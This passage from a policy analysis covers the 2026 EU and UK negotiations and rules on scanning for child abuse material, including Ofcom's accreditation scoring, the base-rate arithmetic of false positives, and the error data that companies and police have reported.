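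Views within the EU institutions have varied. TechRadar's *Chat Control* reported in December 2025 that the responsible commissioner, Magnus Brunner, backed Parliament's position on targeted scanning. Less than a year later, the Commission complained that Parliament's negotiators had become extremely unyielding. In the Council, Meister counts Italy, Poland and Austria among the sceptics, while France and Hungary want voluntary detection to cover as much as possible.

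### Europol's request for other crimes

The clearest attempt to extend scanning beyond child abuse came from Europol in July 2022, about two months after the Commission published its proposal. According to minutes of a meeting between De Bolle and the Commission's home affairs department, Europol said that detection would be useful against other kinds of crime too and suggested including them in the regulation. Balkan Insight, an investigative news site, obtained the minutes and reported on them in September 2023.

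Europol also argued that the police should receive the data unfiltered, including reports that the EU Centre would have held back, because an innocent picture might contain information that would one day help an investigation. Under that proposal, a family whose holiday photograph triggered a false alarm would have ended up in a police database because the photograph might be useful for something else.

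The Commission replied that Europol should be realistic about what was achievable, given how sensitive the proposal was. This put off the request without rejecting it in principle. In the four years since, the Commission, Parliament and the Council have all kept child sexual abuse as the only target.

Critics had predicted that agencies would ask for more as soon as a scanner was proposed, and Europol did so before the legislature had begun to amend the bill. It made the request in private, and the public learned of it only because journalists obtained the minutes. Defenders can answer that the Commission refused, citing political sensitivity. But that sensitivity is greatest while a law is being negotiated and may fade once scanning is routine, so the refusal is better evidence of how the law was made than of how it would be used later.

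### The talks in late 2026

By June 2026 the three institutions had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted content out of the permanent law, but they still disagreed about scanning everything else. At the sixth trilogue, on 29 September, they settled the tasks of the EU Centre, which may itself search publicly accessible content for known and new material. They did not agree on private messages.

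The Irish government, which chaired the Council in the second half of the year, proposed to tie such scanning to "search plans", in which a service would apparently describe its detection technology and its precautions against errors. Rudl reports that even the German negotiators were unsure what the term meant. A search could cover specific parts of a service or, "where possible", individual users. A service could treat all of its private chats as one part and decide that singling out users was not possible. Its plan would then describe a general scan without narrowing it.

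The negotiators also disagreed about whether administrative authorities, as well as courts, should be able to issue detection orders. This affects function creep because a judge who has no part in the search is better placed to refuse to extend scanning to a new purpose than an agency responsible for making the search succeed.

*Chat Control 2* (Alexandersson, 2026) summarises a note in which the Irish chair admitted it had no mandate to accept Parliament's targeted orders for private messages. Some governments opposed orders against specific users, and others opposed any order that would lead to indiscriminate scanning. The chair thought some of these governments might accept search plans and later review if these did not hinder or delay voluntary scanning.

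A German diplomatic cable of 18 November showed that governments disagreed about what services should be free to look for. The French news service Contexte first reported on the cable, and the German site netzpolitik.org then published it in full. At least nine countries wanted to allow searches for known material, new material and grooming. Several others supported known and new material, and some wanted known material only. Grooming was a red line for France and Hungary. France described the exclusion of encrypted messages as a concession that governments had already made to Parliament. Calling it a concession treats the 2022 proposal as the starting point, although no EU law has ever required the scanning of encrypted messages.

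According to the cable, the Irish chair had reached compromises with Parliament's lead negotiator, Javier Zarzalejos, but the other political groups' negotiators would not support them. The chair considered these negotiators "hardline" and was thinking of bringing in the group leaders. Gregorová said she was worried about a strategy of going around the negotiators. The Irish government denied contacting the group leaders.

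A newer Irish text, dated 27 November, leaked on 1 December. Reuter reports that the German Bar Association warned the text would delete the explicit protection of end-to-end encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning. The association thinks services could then introduce client-side scanning of their own accord. The deletion would not require anyone to scan a phone, but it would undo, in a permanent law, the one limit that Parliament had added in July. The official target would stay the same, which fits Naarttijärvi's warning that safeguards can weaken while the stated purpose remains in place.

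The negotiators were also considering a package that would combine permanent voluntary scanning with broader detection orders than Parliament wanted. Konstantin Macher of Digitale Gesellschaft, a German civil liberties group, called this ridiculous because the dispute was about whether to have mass surveillance or targeted measures, and the package contained both. Child-protection organisations wanted a quick agreement. *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law* (O'Keeffe, 2026) reports that the Internet Watch Foundation told the Irish government that children's safety was at risk unless the sides agreed "without delay".

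The member states' ambassadors met on 2 December to discuss a new mandate for the Irish chair. The main points were still unresolved that evening, and the negotiators were due to meet again on 8 December for what the Irish chair hoped would be the last round. If they fail to agree, Regulation 2026/1881 continues to apply until 3 April 2028, and both institutions will again have to decide whether to renew the exemption or let it lapse.

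## The UK Online Safety Act and the spread of detection technology

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 has no expiry date, unlike the EU's permission for scanning, which has to be renewed every few years. The act lets the regulator, Ofcom, recommend detection technology in codes of practice, but only for content that users share publicly. Ofcom can also order a named service to use such technology by issuing a Technology Notice under section 121. For child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA) content, a notice can cover private messages too. The codes have grown quickly since 2024, but by mid-November 2026 Ofcom had not announced any accredited tool that a notice could require.

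In *Ofcom's proactive technology measures*, the internet lawyer Graham Smith (2025) argues that the Online Safety Act's preventive duties are general monitoring obligations of the kind EU law prohibits, and that Ofcom is gradually specifying what they require.

### From child abuse images to intimate images

Ofcom completed its first code on illegal content in December 2024. For services where users share content, it recommended detecting CSAM automatically in two ways, by hash matching and by checking web addresses against a list of known abuse pages. An earlier draft had also proposed searching for keywords associated with fraud, but Ofcom left this out and said it would return to the subject.

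In June 2025 Ofcom proposed a much longer list of measures, including hash matching for intimate image abuse and for terrorist images. It later decided to deal with intimate images first because it saw an urgent need to protect women and girls. Ofcom's *Detecting intimate image abuse* (2026), the 18 May statement confirming the measure, argues that the harm is widespread and seems to be growing, that generative AI is making it worse, and that some services already use hash matching against it effectively. The amendment went before Parliament on 1 June, according to MLex's *UK draft intimate image abuse detection rules to start parliamentary scrutiny* (2026). It came into force on 30 September.

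The measure covers higher-risk services and search engines. Which ones it covers depends on their risk, their type and in some cases whether they have more than 700,000 UK users, according to the law firm Wiggin's *Illegal Content*. *Draft amendments to illegal content codes of practice for user-to-user services* limits the measure to pictures and videos communicated publicly, and to cases where hash matching is "technically feasible". It also distinguishes verified from unverified hashes. A hash is verified only if somebody had determined that the picture was intimate image abuse by the time the hash entered the database. A hash that a victim makes on her own phone through StopNCII would normally be unverified, since nobody else has seen the picture.

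dig.watch's *UK proposes hash-matching rules to combat intimate image abuse in search results* describes the proposed rules for search engines. When content matches an unverified hash for the first time, the provider treats it as potentially illegal and reviews it. For other matches, the provider may skip the review if it is confident enough in the match. It should delete hashes that turn out to be wrong. At least every six months, it should also check the system's precision and its recall, the share of targeted images that the system catches. Ofcom drafted separate guidance on what proportion of matches people should review.

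Three weeks before the deadline, Ofcom (2026) reminded platforms that a company risks fines of up to 10% of its worldwide revenue if it neither adopts hash matching nor curbs intimate image abuse by equally effective means. It began an enforcement programme the same day. Ofcom's *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026) reports that by 26 October the regulator had contacted 25 high-risk services and opened investigations into the providers of two pornography sites. Several services were adopting StopNCII's system, and several others had blocked British visitors.

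The extension to intimate images was not function creep by Koops's definition. Ofcom consulted on the new target separately and gave reasons specific to it. It also wrote a different rule for unchecked hashes instead of copying the one for CSAM. The government's *Explanatory memorandum draft amendments to the illegal content codes of practice* has a section headed "What was the previous policy, how is this different?"

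The existing technology still made the decision easier, consistent with Volokh's cost mechanism. David Wright, whose charity runs StopNCII, welcomed the new requirement, saying that "the infrastructure is already in place and ready for platforms to use", in reference to a database built for intimate images. The UK requirement therefore relied less on the CSAM lists than on a parallel system that companies had already adopted voluntarily.

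### Terrorism, new images and fraud

The government laid most of the remaining proposals before Parliament on 16 November 2026. They include hash matching for terrorist material and the detection of previously unidentified CSAM, according to the minister's written statement, *Updates to Ofcom’s Online Safety Codes of Practice* (Murray, 2026). If neither House objects within 40 days, Ofcom may issue the codes, and the measures take effect 21 days later. The 40-day period was still running in early December. Martin (2026), in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*, expects the measures to start in February 2027.

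The package extends scanning to terrorism content and adds the detection of new CSAM. It also widens the consequences of a match, since services would have to permanently ban adults who share CSAM or groom children. Ofcom allows exceptions for victims, and possibly for people who promptly report unwanted images, because otherwise someone could get an enemy banned by sending them CSAM. Hash matching for CSAM would also cover more pornography sites. In *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery*, the Internet Watch Foundation credits this change partly to its own evidence.

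Martin reports that Ofcom's revised guidance lets a platform judge a whole group chat by its profile picture, its description, or coded terms that a British police report supports. This affects encrypted services too, because nobody has to read a message. Ofcom acknowledged that the change "may interfere significantly with users' privacy". A member who has posted nothing illegal could lose the group because of the name somebody else gave it.

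Ofcom's most open-ended proposal, made in 2025, was for certain large platforms to investigate whether suitable technology existed for detecting fraud and some other offences, and to adopt it if so. Ofcom called this "principles-based". Smith objected that the proposal described an evaluation process but set no concrete limits on how the technology should operate, although human rights law requires restrictions on expression to be clear and certain. The proposal would also have let each company decide much of what its scanner would look for. In November 2026 Ofcom dropped the fraud measure, saying it had "a high degree of confidence" only in tools for detecting CSAM images.

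| Change | Direction | Position in early December 2026 | Weighed afresh? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash matching for intimate images | Target | In force | Yes |
| Hash matching for terrorist images | Target | Before Parliament | By Ofcom; Parliament can still refuse |
| Detection of new CSAM | Method | Before Parliament, in a new code | By Ofcom; Parliament can still refuse |
| Permanent bans for CSAM and grooming | Consequence | Before Parliament | By Ofcom, with exceptions; Parliament can still refuse |
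| Judging encrypted groups by their names and pictures | Place | In Ofcom's revised guidance | By Ofcom, which acknowledged the cost to privacy |
| Automatic detection of fraud | Target | Dropped for now | Yes, and Ofcom declined |

Ofcom dropped fraud detection, which is some evidence that a regulator will refuse an extension when the technology isn't good enough. But the refusal may not last. According to Murray, Ofcom plans to consult in spring 2027 on extending detection technology to more harms. It will then have a code ready to extend, because DCMS's *Updates to the Illegal Content and Protection of Children Codes of Practice* (2026) lists a separate new code for detecting unknown content. The extension will not be function creep if Ofcom consults on each harm and rejects those the tools handle badly, but it will be much closer if Ofcom adds several at once because the code already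 covers CSAM.

### Who can add an offence or a purpose

A new offence can become a possible target for detection technology without anyone amending a code. The act defines terrorism content and CSEA content by two lists of offences in its schedules, and a third list contains other priority offences such as fraud. The Secretary of State can change these lists by regulations, which both Houses must approve. For the third list, the minister must consider how common the content is and how much harm it does. In a memorandum on the bill published by UK Parliament, the government defended its powers to make regulations by arguing that online harms change faster than Parliament can find time for new acts. In 2024 the government added the new offence of sharing intimate images to the third list, well before Ofcom recommended hash matching for it.

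The scope of the Online Safety Act can also widen through a different law. Inviting support for a banned terrorist organisation is one of the Act's listed terrorism offences, so whenever ministers ban another group, more speech becomes terrorism content. In July 2025 Parliament banned the protest group Palestine Action and two other organisations in a single order. Members could not vote on the three separately, and they debated the ban, not what platforms should detect. The ban has since been contested in court. A content scanner would need new hashes or instructions to find posts supporting the group, but the Act itself would not have to change. This is the clearest route to function creep in the British system, because a vote to ban a group also widens the range of speech the Act treats as terrorism content.

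Parliament has a weaker check on codes than on the offence lists. Ofcom drafts a code and consults on it, and the minister lays the draft before Parliament. The minister can first direct Ofcom to change the draft in exceptional cases, such as for national security reasons. Members can reject a draft but not amend it, and if they do nothing it goes ahead. Inaction therefore favours the scanning measure, as it did at the European Parliament's second reading in July 2026. This leaves Ofcom to do most of the fresh consideration.

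Ofcom is under pressure to act faster. In evidence to a House of Lords committee, quoted by Smith (2026) in *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?*, the regulator attributed its slow pace partly to its duties to consult, gather robust evidence and take account of human rights law, and promised to find ways to work faster. Even the fast-tracked measure on intimate images took 15 months from consultation to enforcement. The delay is frustrating for victims, but it comes largely from the steps that make an extension of scanning a fresh decision.

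### From accreditation to a Technology Notice

A service must comply with a Technology Notice and cannot propose a different method instead. Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology Annex 10* (2026) sets out how the reach of a notice depends on the type of content. Ofcom can require a service to use accredited technology to detect terrorism content only in public communications, but it can require scanning of both public and private communications for CSEA content. It can also order a service to use its best endeavours to develop or find suitable technology against CSEA content, so a company might have to try to build a scanner that does not yet exist.

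When Ofcom decides whether content is public, the act requires it to consider factors such as how many people can see the content, what restrictions apply to access, and how easily viewers can pass it on. Messages in a large group that anyone can join through a link might therefore count as public even if the app encrypts them.

Several steps come before an order to use a particular tool. Ofcom's *Technology Notices consultation* describes the first two, and the act prescribes the others.

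1. Ofcom advises the Secretary of State on minimum standards of accuracy, and the Secretary of State approves and publishes them.
2. Ofcom, or a body that it appoints, accredits a tool that meets the standards.
3. Ofcom obtains a report on the service from a "skilled person", an expert whom it appoints or approves.
4. Ofcom sends the service a warning notice explaining what it intends to require, and the service can respond.
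5. Ofcom decides whether the order is necessary and proportionate. It has to consider how common the content is, the risks to privacy and free expression, and whether something less intrusive would work.

A notice can last for up to 36 months, and the service can appeal to a tribunal. Ofcom may issue another notice only if it again finds this necessary and proportionate. It must also report to Parliament every year on how it uses the power, and its report for 2025 still described work on the standards and guidance. These rules give Ofcom repeated chances to reconsider a scanner's scope. However, no judge has to approve a notice before Ofcom issues it, so the body that wants the scanning is also the first to decide whether the case for it is good enough.

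The act does not exempt end-to-end encrypted services. A notice requiring a service to use accredited technology also requires it to make any design changes the technology needs to work. On an encrypted service, that would probably mean client-side scanning or weaker encryption. During the bill's last stages in 2023, Signal and WhatsApp said they would rather leave Britain than weaken their encryption. In September that year, the minister Lord Parkinson told the House of Lords that Ofcom could issue such a notice only where technically feasible, and only if the technology had been accredited as accurate in detecting child sexual abuse content alone.

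The assurance about detecting "only" that content addresses the fear of function creep. But it described how the act would operate, and the act itself does not ban scanning encrypted messages, so a later government could explain the same power differently. The assurance also depends heavily on what the accreditation process tests.

### How the accuracy standards score a tool

The government published the *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026) on 4 September. The standards followed Ofcom's advice, which included a full draft dated 8 May. The draft is best understood as an audit of the developer's evidence, and it does not prescribe a single test for every scanner.

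In the draft, assessors ask a developer questions under 16 objectives, which belong to four principles: technical performance, fairness, robustness and maintainability. An answer earns 5 points if the evidence is robust and comprehensive, 1 point if it has notable limitations, and none if the evidence is missing or seems misleading. The score for an objective or a principle is

100 × points earned / (5 × number of questions).

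The overall score weights the first three principles at 30% each and maintainability at 10%:

overall score = 0.3T + 0.3F + 0.3R + 0.1M.

A tool must score at least 80 on the performance metrics objective, 40 on every other objective, 60 on each principle and 60 overall.

Suppose a company submits a classifier for new CSAM, and each objective has five questions. (Ofcom sets the real questions, and the grades here are invented.) For performance metrics, the classifier scores 5 points on four questions and 1 on the fifth, for a total of 21 out of 25, or 84 out of 100. Every other objective scores at least 40, and the principles' scores are as follows.

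| Principle | Points earned | Maximum | Score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical performance | 64 | 100 | 64.0 | 19.2 |
| Fairness | 46 | 75 | 61.3 | 18.4 |
| Robustness | 80 | 125 | 64.0 | 19.2 |
| Maintainability | 84 | 100 | 84.0 | 8.4 |
| **Overall** | | | | **65.2** |

The classifier passes. If the assessors find notable limitations in one more answer on performance metrics, that objective falls to 17 out of 25, or 68, and the classifier fails, although its overall score is still 64. Good paperwork on other objectives therefore cannot make up for missing the threshold of 80 on this one.

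The draft sets no maximum false positive rate, the share of harmless items that a tool may wrongly flag. The developer has to measure that rate and show that the results make the tool suitable for its intended services. A tool that wrongly flags one harmless picture in 1,000 and another that flags one in 100,000 could in principle earn the same marks if their developers tested them equally well. This flexibility has some justification, because a single limit would hardly suit both an image hash and a classifier for conversations. Ofcom also stresses that accreditation does not mean it will consider a notice proportionate. But the phrase "minimum standards of accuracy" suggests a guaranteed level of accuracy, while the draft mainly ensures that someone has examined the evidence for a tool's accuracy.

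An exemption in the draft can raise a tool's score. Some developers build tools without access to the training data, often because possessing CSAM is illegal. If they have a valid reason for lacking evidence on bias or data processing, the assessors leave those objectives out of the calculation. In the example, the fairness score would then depend only on whether people can understand the tool's decisions. If that objective scored 68, the fairness score would rise from 61.3 to 68, even though the developer had supplied less evidence.

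None of the draft's 16 objectives covers whether somebody could set the tool to look for something else, which is the most important omission for function creep. The draft does include security against tampering and documented updates. Developers also get credit for being able to modify a tool in response to new threats, which is sensible because offenders keep changing their methods, but it also makes the tool easier to adapt to other uses. By law, accreditation covers the detection of terrorism or CSEA content "as the case may be", so a tool accredited for one would need a separate assessment for the other. This would stop Ofcom from openly ordering the use of a CSEA tool against terrorism, but it would not stop a company, or another authority with its own powers, from reusing the software.

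### Scanning on devices and the fear of repurposing

Campaigners for scanning on phones, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, want to go beyond both of the act's routes. In the House of Lords, the former education minister Lord Nash proposed amending a children's bill to require tamper-proof software on phones and tablets that would prevent anyone from recording, sending or viewing CSAM. The government's December 2025 strategy on violence against women and girls instead aimed to make it impossible for children to take, share or view nude images, with the help of nudity detection on their devices.

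Blocking a nude picture on a child's phone is milder than reporting an adult to the police, but the target is broader because a nudity detector responds to lawful pictures as well as illegal ones. The detector would also have to be a classifier. As with upload prevention, the government might later want the system to report pictures as well as block them, or to cover adults' phones as well as children's. A minister who wanted a fresh decision on each change would have to put each one to Parliament separately.

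In June 2026 the government announced a ban on social media for under-16s rather than rely on detection alone. In *June progress statement*, Kendall (2026), then the minister responsible, told Ofcom that more than 116,000 people and organisations had responded to the consultation behind the package and that the government urgently needed to build on the Online Safety Act. Given so much public support for doing more, further proposals for devices are likely.

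Ofcom answered in November that it "does not have powers under the Act to regulate devices", as Martin reports. This rules out using the codes to put a scanner into a phone's operating system, but not scanning inside a messaging app, which belongs to a service that Ofcom regulates. Ofcom left the question of scanning in apps to section 121. It also said that its new rules would not apply where they would "materially compromise the security" of a service, but that high costs or the need to redesign a service would not justify an exemption.

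The Online Safety Act limits what Ofcom may order, and a notice for any purpose beyond terrorism and CSEA content would need a new act of Parliament. Critics may still fear repurposing because other authorities have their own powers. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister can order a company, usually in secret, to maintain the ability to assist with surveillance warrants, if a judicial commissioner approves. Whether such an order could redirect a scanner built for a Technology Notice is untested, and a warrant would still have to authorise the surveillance itself. But the public would learn nothing about this use from Ofcom's consultations, accreditation or annual reports, and the accuracy standards would not apply.

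## False positives and what happens when the target changes

Britain's draft accuracy standards set no limit on the share of harmless items a tool may wrongly flag. On a large messaging service, that rate determines whether nearly all flags are right or nearly all are wrong. This rate also differs greatly between targets, so extending a scanner to a new harm changes how many innocent people it flags.

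### Why rare targets produce mostly wrong flags

Let π be the share of scanned items that are illegal, r the share of those that the scanner detects, and f the false positive rate. The precision, the share of flagged items that really are illegal, is then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

Suppose a service scans a billion items, one in a million is illegal, and the scanner detects 90% of the illegal ones. (These inputs are illustrative.)

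| False positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 900 | about 1,000,000 | 0.09% |
| 0.001% | 900 | about 10,000 | 8% |
| One in a billion | 900 | about 1 | 99.9% |

The scanner in the first row correctly clears 99.9% of harmless items, yet only one flag in about 1,100 is correct, because harmless items outnumber illegal ones by a million to one.

One in a million is a realistic order of magnitude for the share of scanned items that are child sexual abuse material (CSAM). According to the European Commission's *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2025), a review of voluntary scanning, Microsoft processed 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024 and identified about 26,000 as CSAM, or 2.7 per million, though it may have missed others.

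If the legislature adds a second, equally rare target, and the tool for it also has a false positive rate of 0.1%, the number of wrong flags roughly doubles, to two million. Precision stays the same because the correct flags double too. If the first scanner was instead a hash matcher with one false match per billion, adding the second tool raises the number of wrong flags from one to about a million, so the accuracy of the original scanner is no argument for the extension.

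### How both sides have confused the rates

In *Chat Control or Child Protection?* (2022), a reply to Levy and Robinson, Ross Anderson, a Cambridge security engineer and co-author of *Bugs in our Pockets*, applied this reasoning to text scanning. He estimated that a filter which sees only the text of a message can hardly get its error rate much below 5–10%. He thought a filter needed a false positive rate of 0.01% to be deployable and 0.001% to be effective. Even at 0.001%, scanning the 10 billion messages that people in the EU exchanged each day would produce 100,000 false positives a day. Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) needed 200 staff to assess about that many alerts in a year.

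Anderson also accused the Commission of an arithmetic mistake. In an internal paper, the Commission had assumed 10% false positives and calculated them as 10% of a million correct detections. Anderson replied that the 10% applied to all messages, which would mean a billion false alarms a day, or 625 for every police officer in Europe. The Commission's figure was roughly correct if the 10% was the share of flags that were wrong, while Anderson's was roughly correct if it was the share of harmless messages that the tool flagged.

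*Text mining is harder than you think* (2022), a post on Light Blue Touchpaper, the blog of Anderson's own research group, blurs the same distinction. It converts a precision of 92% in detecting hate speech into a "false-alarm rate of 8%" and applies that rate to all 10 billion messages. A precision of 92% means that 8% of flags were wrong. The tool would have flagged about 8% of harmless messages only if roughly half of the test messages were hate speech.

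Vendors' precision figures depend on how common illegal material is in the content scanned. The Commission repeats a claim by Thorn, an American child-protection organisation that sells detection software, that its classifier can reach 99% precision, "meaning a 0.1% false positive rate". When the classifier detects 90% of illegal items, both numbers can be true only if about one item in ten is illegal. On a service where one in a million is illegal, the same false positive rate gives a precision below 0.1%. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety tool, similarly notes that precision on a test set that is half harmful and half harmless reveals little about how many wrong flags a moderator will see when harm is rare.

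### What companies reported to the Commission

Five companies supplied data for the Commission's 2025 review. None reported errors separately for each technology, and they did not all count errors the same way.

| Company | Error ratio in 2024 | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.54% (10 of 1,834) | Hash matches that a human reviewer did not confirm |
| Meta | 0.12% (1,800 of 1.5 million) | Items restored, or account actions reversed, after an appeal |
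| Yubo, a social app | 13% | Cases flagged as grooming on which moderators took no action |
| LinkedIn | 0% (0 of 0) | Account restrictions reversed on appeal |
| Microsoft | None | It had too little data to calculate one |

Google's and Yubo's ratios are the shares of flags that were wrong, so they can't be compared with the one-in-50-billion rate the Commission quotes from tests of PhotoDNA. Google's ratio is the best evidence here of how accurate hash matching is in use, because a person checked the matches, and it supports the defenders' claim that nearly all such matches are correct. Meta's ratio is much weaker evidence, because an innocent user counts as a correct detection if they never appealed or if Meta wrongly refused their appeal. Users appealed about 76,900 of Meta's decisions in 2024, and 2.3% of those appeals succeeded.

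The Commission concluded that it had too little data to judge whether the scanning was proportionate, but that there were "no indications" that it was disproportionate. Breyer, in *Chat control evaluation report*, objects to making the exemption permanent on this basis. Missing data cannot show a low error rate, as he says, or a high one. The gaps also limit what legislators can learn before the next renewal. Companies did not use the Commission's standard reporting form, arguing that it had come too late in the reporting period.

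### A million false matches at Amazon

Hash matching is accurate only if the operator sets a strict threshold. In a letter to US Senator Chuck Grassley, Amazon said that in 2025 it had reported 1,098,047 instances of possible CSAM, found in public web data that it collected to train AI models. Human reviewers later confirmed 4,376 of them. The other 99.6% were false positives, and Amazon retracted those reports.

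These reports came from comparing Amazon's training data with hashes of known CSAM, not from an experimental classifier, according to Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (The Star, 2026) reports that the company said it had deliberately used an "over-inclusive threshold" to avoid missing anything.

Amazon (2026) states in its transparency report that it scanned billions of items. If that means at least two billion, the false positive rate was at most about 0.055%, or one in 1,800 harmless items. Even at that low rate, precision was only 0.4%, roughly as the formula predicts for a rare target.

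The scan covered web data, not users' messages, so nobody lost an account. But the false matches distorted public statistics. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 1.5 million reports connected with generative AI, more than 1.1 million of them from Amazon. A legislator who used the total to measure AI-related abuse would have greatly overestimated it.

### Wrong, lawful or unusable

A report may lead to no investigation because of a technical error, such as the scanner matching a harmless picture to a listed one. The match may also be correct, but the content not criminal in the country that receives the report. For example, US federal law treats sexually explicit images of anyone under 18 as CSAM, while German law exempts people who make such a picture of a consenting partner aged 14 to 17 purely for personal use. A report may also describe a real crime but lack the information police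 need to find the suspect.

National figures usually mix these cases together, and each country counts a different outcome.

| Country and year | Reports received | Outcome counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 2024 | 205,728 | 106,353 criminally relevant under German law | 52% |
| Ireland, 2020 | 4,192 | 852 confirmed as CSAM | 20% |
| Denmark, 2024 | 10,918 | 2,097 cases opened | 19% |
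| UK, 2021 | 102,842 | 20,038 passed to local police | 19% |

The German figures come from the interior ministry, the federal police and the commissioner for child sexual abuse (BMI, BKA and UBSKM, 2025). The share of relevant reports hardly changes from year to year. A Bundestag (2025) paper gives 89,336 relevant reports for 2023, about half of the 180,287 that Germany received. heise online's *Sexual abuse* quotes the head of the federal police as saying that the agency forwarded cases from the 2024 reports to state authorities about 16,000 times and that its officials were already overwhelmed.

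The other 48% of German reports include correct matches that are lawful in Germany, so critics overstate the scanners' errors when they present the whole group as false alarms, as they sometimes do. Sweden told the Commission that some of the reports it received did not describe crimes under Swedish law. Whether the scanner matched correctly matters less to the person reported, because either way a foreign company has sent the police private content that was not criminal.

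The Irish figures, which the Irish Council for Civil Liberties published in 2022, come closer to separating the causes. The police classed 471 of the 4,192 reports, or 11%, as false positives, and found 409 they could act on. Most of the rest were neither confirmed as CSAM nor classed as false positives. The police had also kept data about people they had already cleared.

The Danish and British shares do not measure accuracy, because one case can cover several reports about the same user, and police may drop a correct report if they cannot trace anyone.

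In the US, missing information makes many reports useless. NCMEC received 21.3 million reports in 2025, and over 10% of those from companies lacked enough detail to determine where the offence took place. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026) summarises NCMEC's complaints about eight companies. Only 4% of Grindr's 111,000 reports contained any information about location. Investigators gave feedback on some of Snapchat's 752,000 reports and judged more than 80% of those unusable. TikTok routinely reported content unrelated to children.

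Companies can fix some of these problems without changing their scanners. By August 2026, NCMEC was reporting improvements at all eight companies, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026). Amazon, for instance, had started having people check matches before it reported them.

The reports still have some value. The BDK, a German detectives' union, says that a considerable share of investigations into child abuse images begins with tips from companies' detection tools. Its claim is somewhat more credible because the union rejects compulsory scanning of private messages.

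### What happened when US law added targets

In the United States, the REPORT Act of 2024 widened what companies must report from CSAM to include the online enticement of children and child sex trafficking, but it did not require them to search for either new category. In 2025 NCMEC received 1.4 million reports of enticement, 158% more than in 2024, while reports of trafficking rose by 323%. NCMEC attributes both increases partly to the act.

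Many of the new reports were poor. NCMEC told the Senate that nearly 1.2 million of Meta's reports about enticement and trafficking had consistency and quality problems, and that police could not pursue many of them. Some came from a classifier that judged an adult account to belong to a child. Meta (2026) acknowledges in its reply that the reports did not explain this judgement well enough for investigators to obtain a warrant. It has since added more of the conversation to the reports and a label that marks the age discrepancy.

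Meta and NCMEC created a separate category for less serious sexual messages so that these would not go straight to investigators. A coding error at NCMEC sent them there anyway until January 2026. Meta says fixing the error cut the number of non-CSAM reports reaching investigators by about 45%.

Congress chose the new targets openly, so this was not function creep. The extension also exposed serious crimes. More than 800 of the enticement reports involved an offender who had travelled to meet a child. But the extension confirms the calculation's practical point that a new target brings its own errors and workload, even when the same companies and reporting system handle it.

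### A father's medical photographs

In August 2022 the New York Times reported the case of a father in San Francisco, whom it called Mark. In February 2021 his toddler's genitals were swollen, and a nurse asked for photographs before a video consultation. The doctor prescribed antibiotics. Mark's phone had automatically uploaded the pictures to Google, whose software flagged them as abuse. Google closed his account and reported him.

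He lost years of email and photographs, and also his phone number, because Google was his mobile provider. The police obtained a warrant for everything in the account, including his searches, location history and messages. They concluded that no crime had occurred, but Google still refused to restore the account. A father in Houston had a very similar experience and did not get his account back either.

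A hash list could not have caused this mistake, since the pictures were new. Human review did not prevent it. Google told the newspaper that its reviewers had seen no rash or redness in Mark's pictures and had later found a video in his account that they also considered problematic. The reviewers did not know about the nurse's request when they judged the pictures.

Anderson explains why companies rarely reverse such decisions. In Britain and the United States, possessing an indecent image of a child can be a crime whatever the reason, so company lawyers want the account permanently removed. A company also bears little of the harm when it wrongly excludes someone. Anderson adds that the NCA keeps British reports indefinitely "for intelligence purposes" even if the police take no action, and that an old report could later bar somebody from working with children. This can happen even if investigators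 dismissed the report as a false positive.

### Accuracy by type of target

The available evidence becomes weaker as scanning moves from copies of known images to content whose meaning depends on the situation.

| Target | Evidence on errors | What the scanner cannot determine from the content |
|---|---|---|
| Known CSAM | At most one false positive in 50 billion in PhotoDNA tests; 0.54% of Google's matches unconfirmed in 2024; 99.6% of Amazon's wrong at a loose threshold | Little, if the list is correct and the threshold strict |
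| New CSAM | Thorn claims a 0.1% false positive rate | The age of a teenager, or why someone took the picture |
| Grooming | Moderators took no action on 13% of Yubo's flags in 2024 and 20% in 2023 | Who the people are, and what the adult intends |
| Terrorist speech | 92% precision in detecting hate speech, a substitute target, in 2018 | Whether someone is promoting, reporting or mocking it |
| Intimate image abuse | No comparable error rate | Whether the person shown agreed |

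Age is a particular difficulty in detecting new CSAM. Anderson cites research that about a third of teenagers send each other explicit pictures. These may be illegal even when both people are willing, and a tool that detected them could suddenly lock many teenagers out of their accounts. Help Net Security reports that the researchers who signed the September 2025 letter saw no evidence that AI could distinguish abuse material from such pictures accurately enough for enforcement. A better model might estimate age more reliably, but the picture still would not show whether one teenager had pressured another into sending it.

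Grooming detection also has a problem with training data. Anderson notes that one widely cited system learned partly from conversations between adults and other adults posing as children, and that it needed between 26 and 161 messages on average to raise an alarm. More recent tests have compared conversations involving real victims, police officers and decoys. *A Fuzzy Evaluation of Sentence Encoders on Grooming Risk Classification* (Bihani and Rayz, 2025) found that models trained for the task missed offenders who used indirect or coded language. *Evaluating Language Models on Grooming Risk Estimation Using Fuzzy Theory* (Bihani, Ringenberg and Rayz, 2025) found that predictions varied most for conversations with a high risk of grooming.

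Both studies tested small language models. The large models of late 2026 understand indirect language far better, so neither these results nor Anderson's estimate of 5–10% is a good guide to what the best systems can now do. But better understanding does not by itself show that a system has a very low false positive rate, which is hard to prove. *SITO* uses a standard statistical method that accounts for test size. Under this method, a tool that makes no mistakes on 200 harmless messages could still have a false positive rate as high as 1.9%. To demonstrate the 0.001% that Anderson considered necessary, a tool would have to judge about 384,000 harmless messages without error. Those messages would also have to resemble real private conversations, which researchers can rarely obtain.

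Judging terrorist content and intimate images depends even more on context. A recording of an attack may be propaganda when one account posts it and news or evidence when another does. Hash matching can find copies of the recording but can't distinguish between these uses. An intimate image may be lawful when the person in it sends it and criminal when a former partner sends the same file, so even a perfect hash match does not prove an offence.

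### Human review and repeated matches

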